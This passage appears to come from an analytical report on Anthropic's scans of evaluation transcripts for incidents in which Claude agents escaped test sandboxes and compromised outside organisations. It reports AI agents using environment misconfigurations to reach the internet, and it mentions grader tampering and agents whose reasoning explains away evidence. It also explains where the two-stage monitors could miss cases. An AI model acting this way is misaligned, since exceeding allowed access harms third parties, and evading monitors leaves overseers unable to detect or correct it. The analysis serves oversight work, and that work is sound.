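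Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't give a number, so the finding doesn't measure human sensitivity, and these reviewers were judging environments rather than single transcripts. But it confirms that reviewers can still miss a problem after it has been correctly flagged. In response, Anthropic has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

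Machine screening can also cover only a small share of transcripts. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

### Anthropic's scans of its own transcripts

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. According to Anthropic, the two affected organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything, so it could not rely on victims to report what its search missed.

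Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a batch that the search had missed and that also had internet access. The batch contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier. The loss seems to have occurred at the first factor in the product, the share of transcripts screened.

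Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

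In a separate August check of recent internal evaluations, automated monitors found that models had used various misconfigurations in their test environments, but none of this had compromised outside systems. A finding of "no other case of similar severity" therefore does not rule out many smaller problems.

### What "no further case" supports

Anthropic's description of the large scan gives no sensitivity for either stage. The only evidence of sensitivity is that the scan found four out of four incidents. If the scan detected each incident independently with the same probability, four successes would have at least a 5% chance whenever that probability was 47% or higher. The result is therefore compatible with a sensitivity of either 50% or 99%.

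The number of further incidents the scan can rule out depends on its sensitivity. By the earlier formula for a pool that a team reads in full, a scan with a sensitivity of 90% would have had a 10% chance of missing a single further incident and, if there were two, a 1% chance of missing both. At a sensitivity of 50%, it would have had a 6% chance of missing all of four further incidents. The number of transcripts doesn't affect these chances. Scanning 481 million instead of 141,000 only brings in incidents that were outside the earlier search.

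The four known incidents are also an easy test of the scan. All four took place in hacking exercises built by one company, with the same kind of misconfiguration, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. The scan may be less sensitive to incidents that look different. If an agent reached the internet through a tool that left no address in the transcript, the first stage could have missed it, and Claude would never have reviewed the transcript.

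The result is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain many more incidents closely resembling the four. It is weaker evidence about outside attacks that unfolded differently. It provides almost no evidence about misbehaviour that never involves the internet, such as tampering with a grader inside a sealed environment, because the first stage did not screen for it.

A developer can measure the missing sensitivity with less effort for machines than for people, because planting 200 test cases among millions of ordinary transcripts adds no human reading until the flags arrive. The developer can therefore run the test at a realistic prevalence. If both machine stages together flag 180 of the 200, their combined sensitivity on such cases is between about 85% and 94%. To test the weaknesses described above, the planted cases should include agents that reach the internet without leaving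 an address, and agents whose written reasoning explains away the evidence against them.
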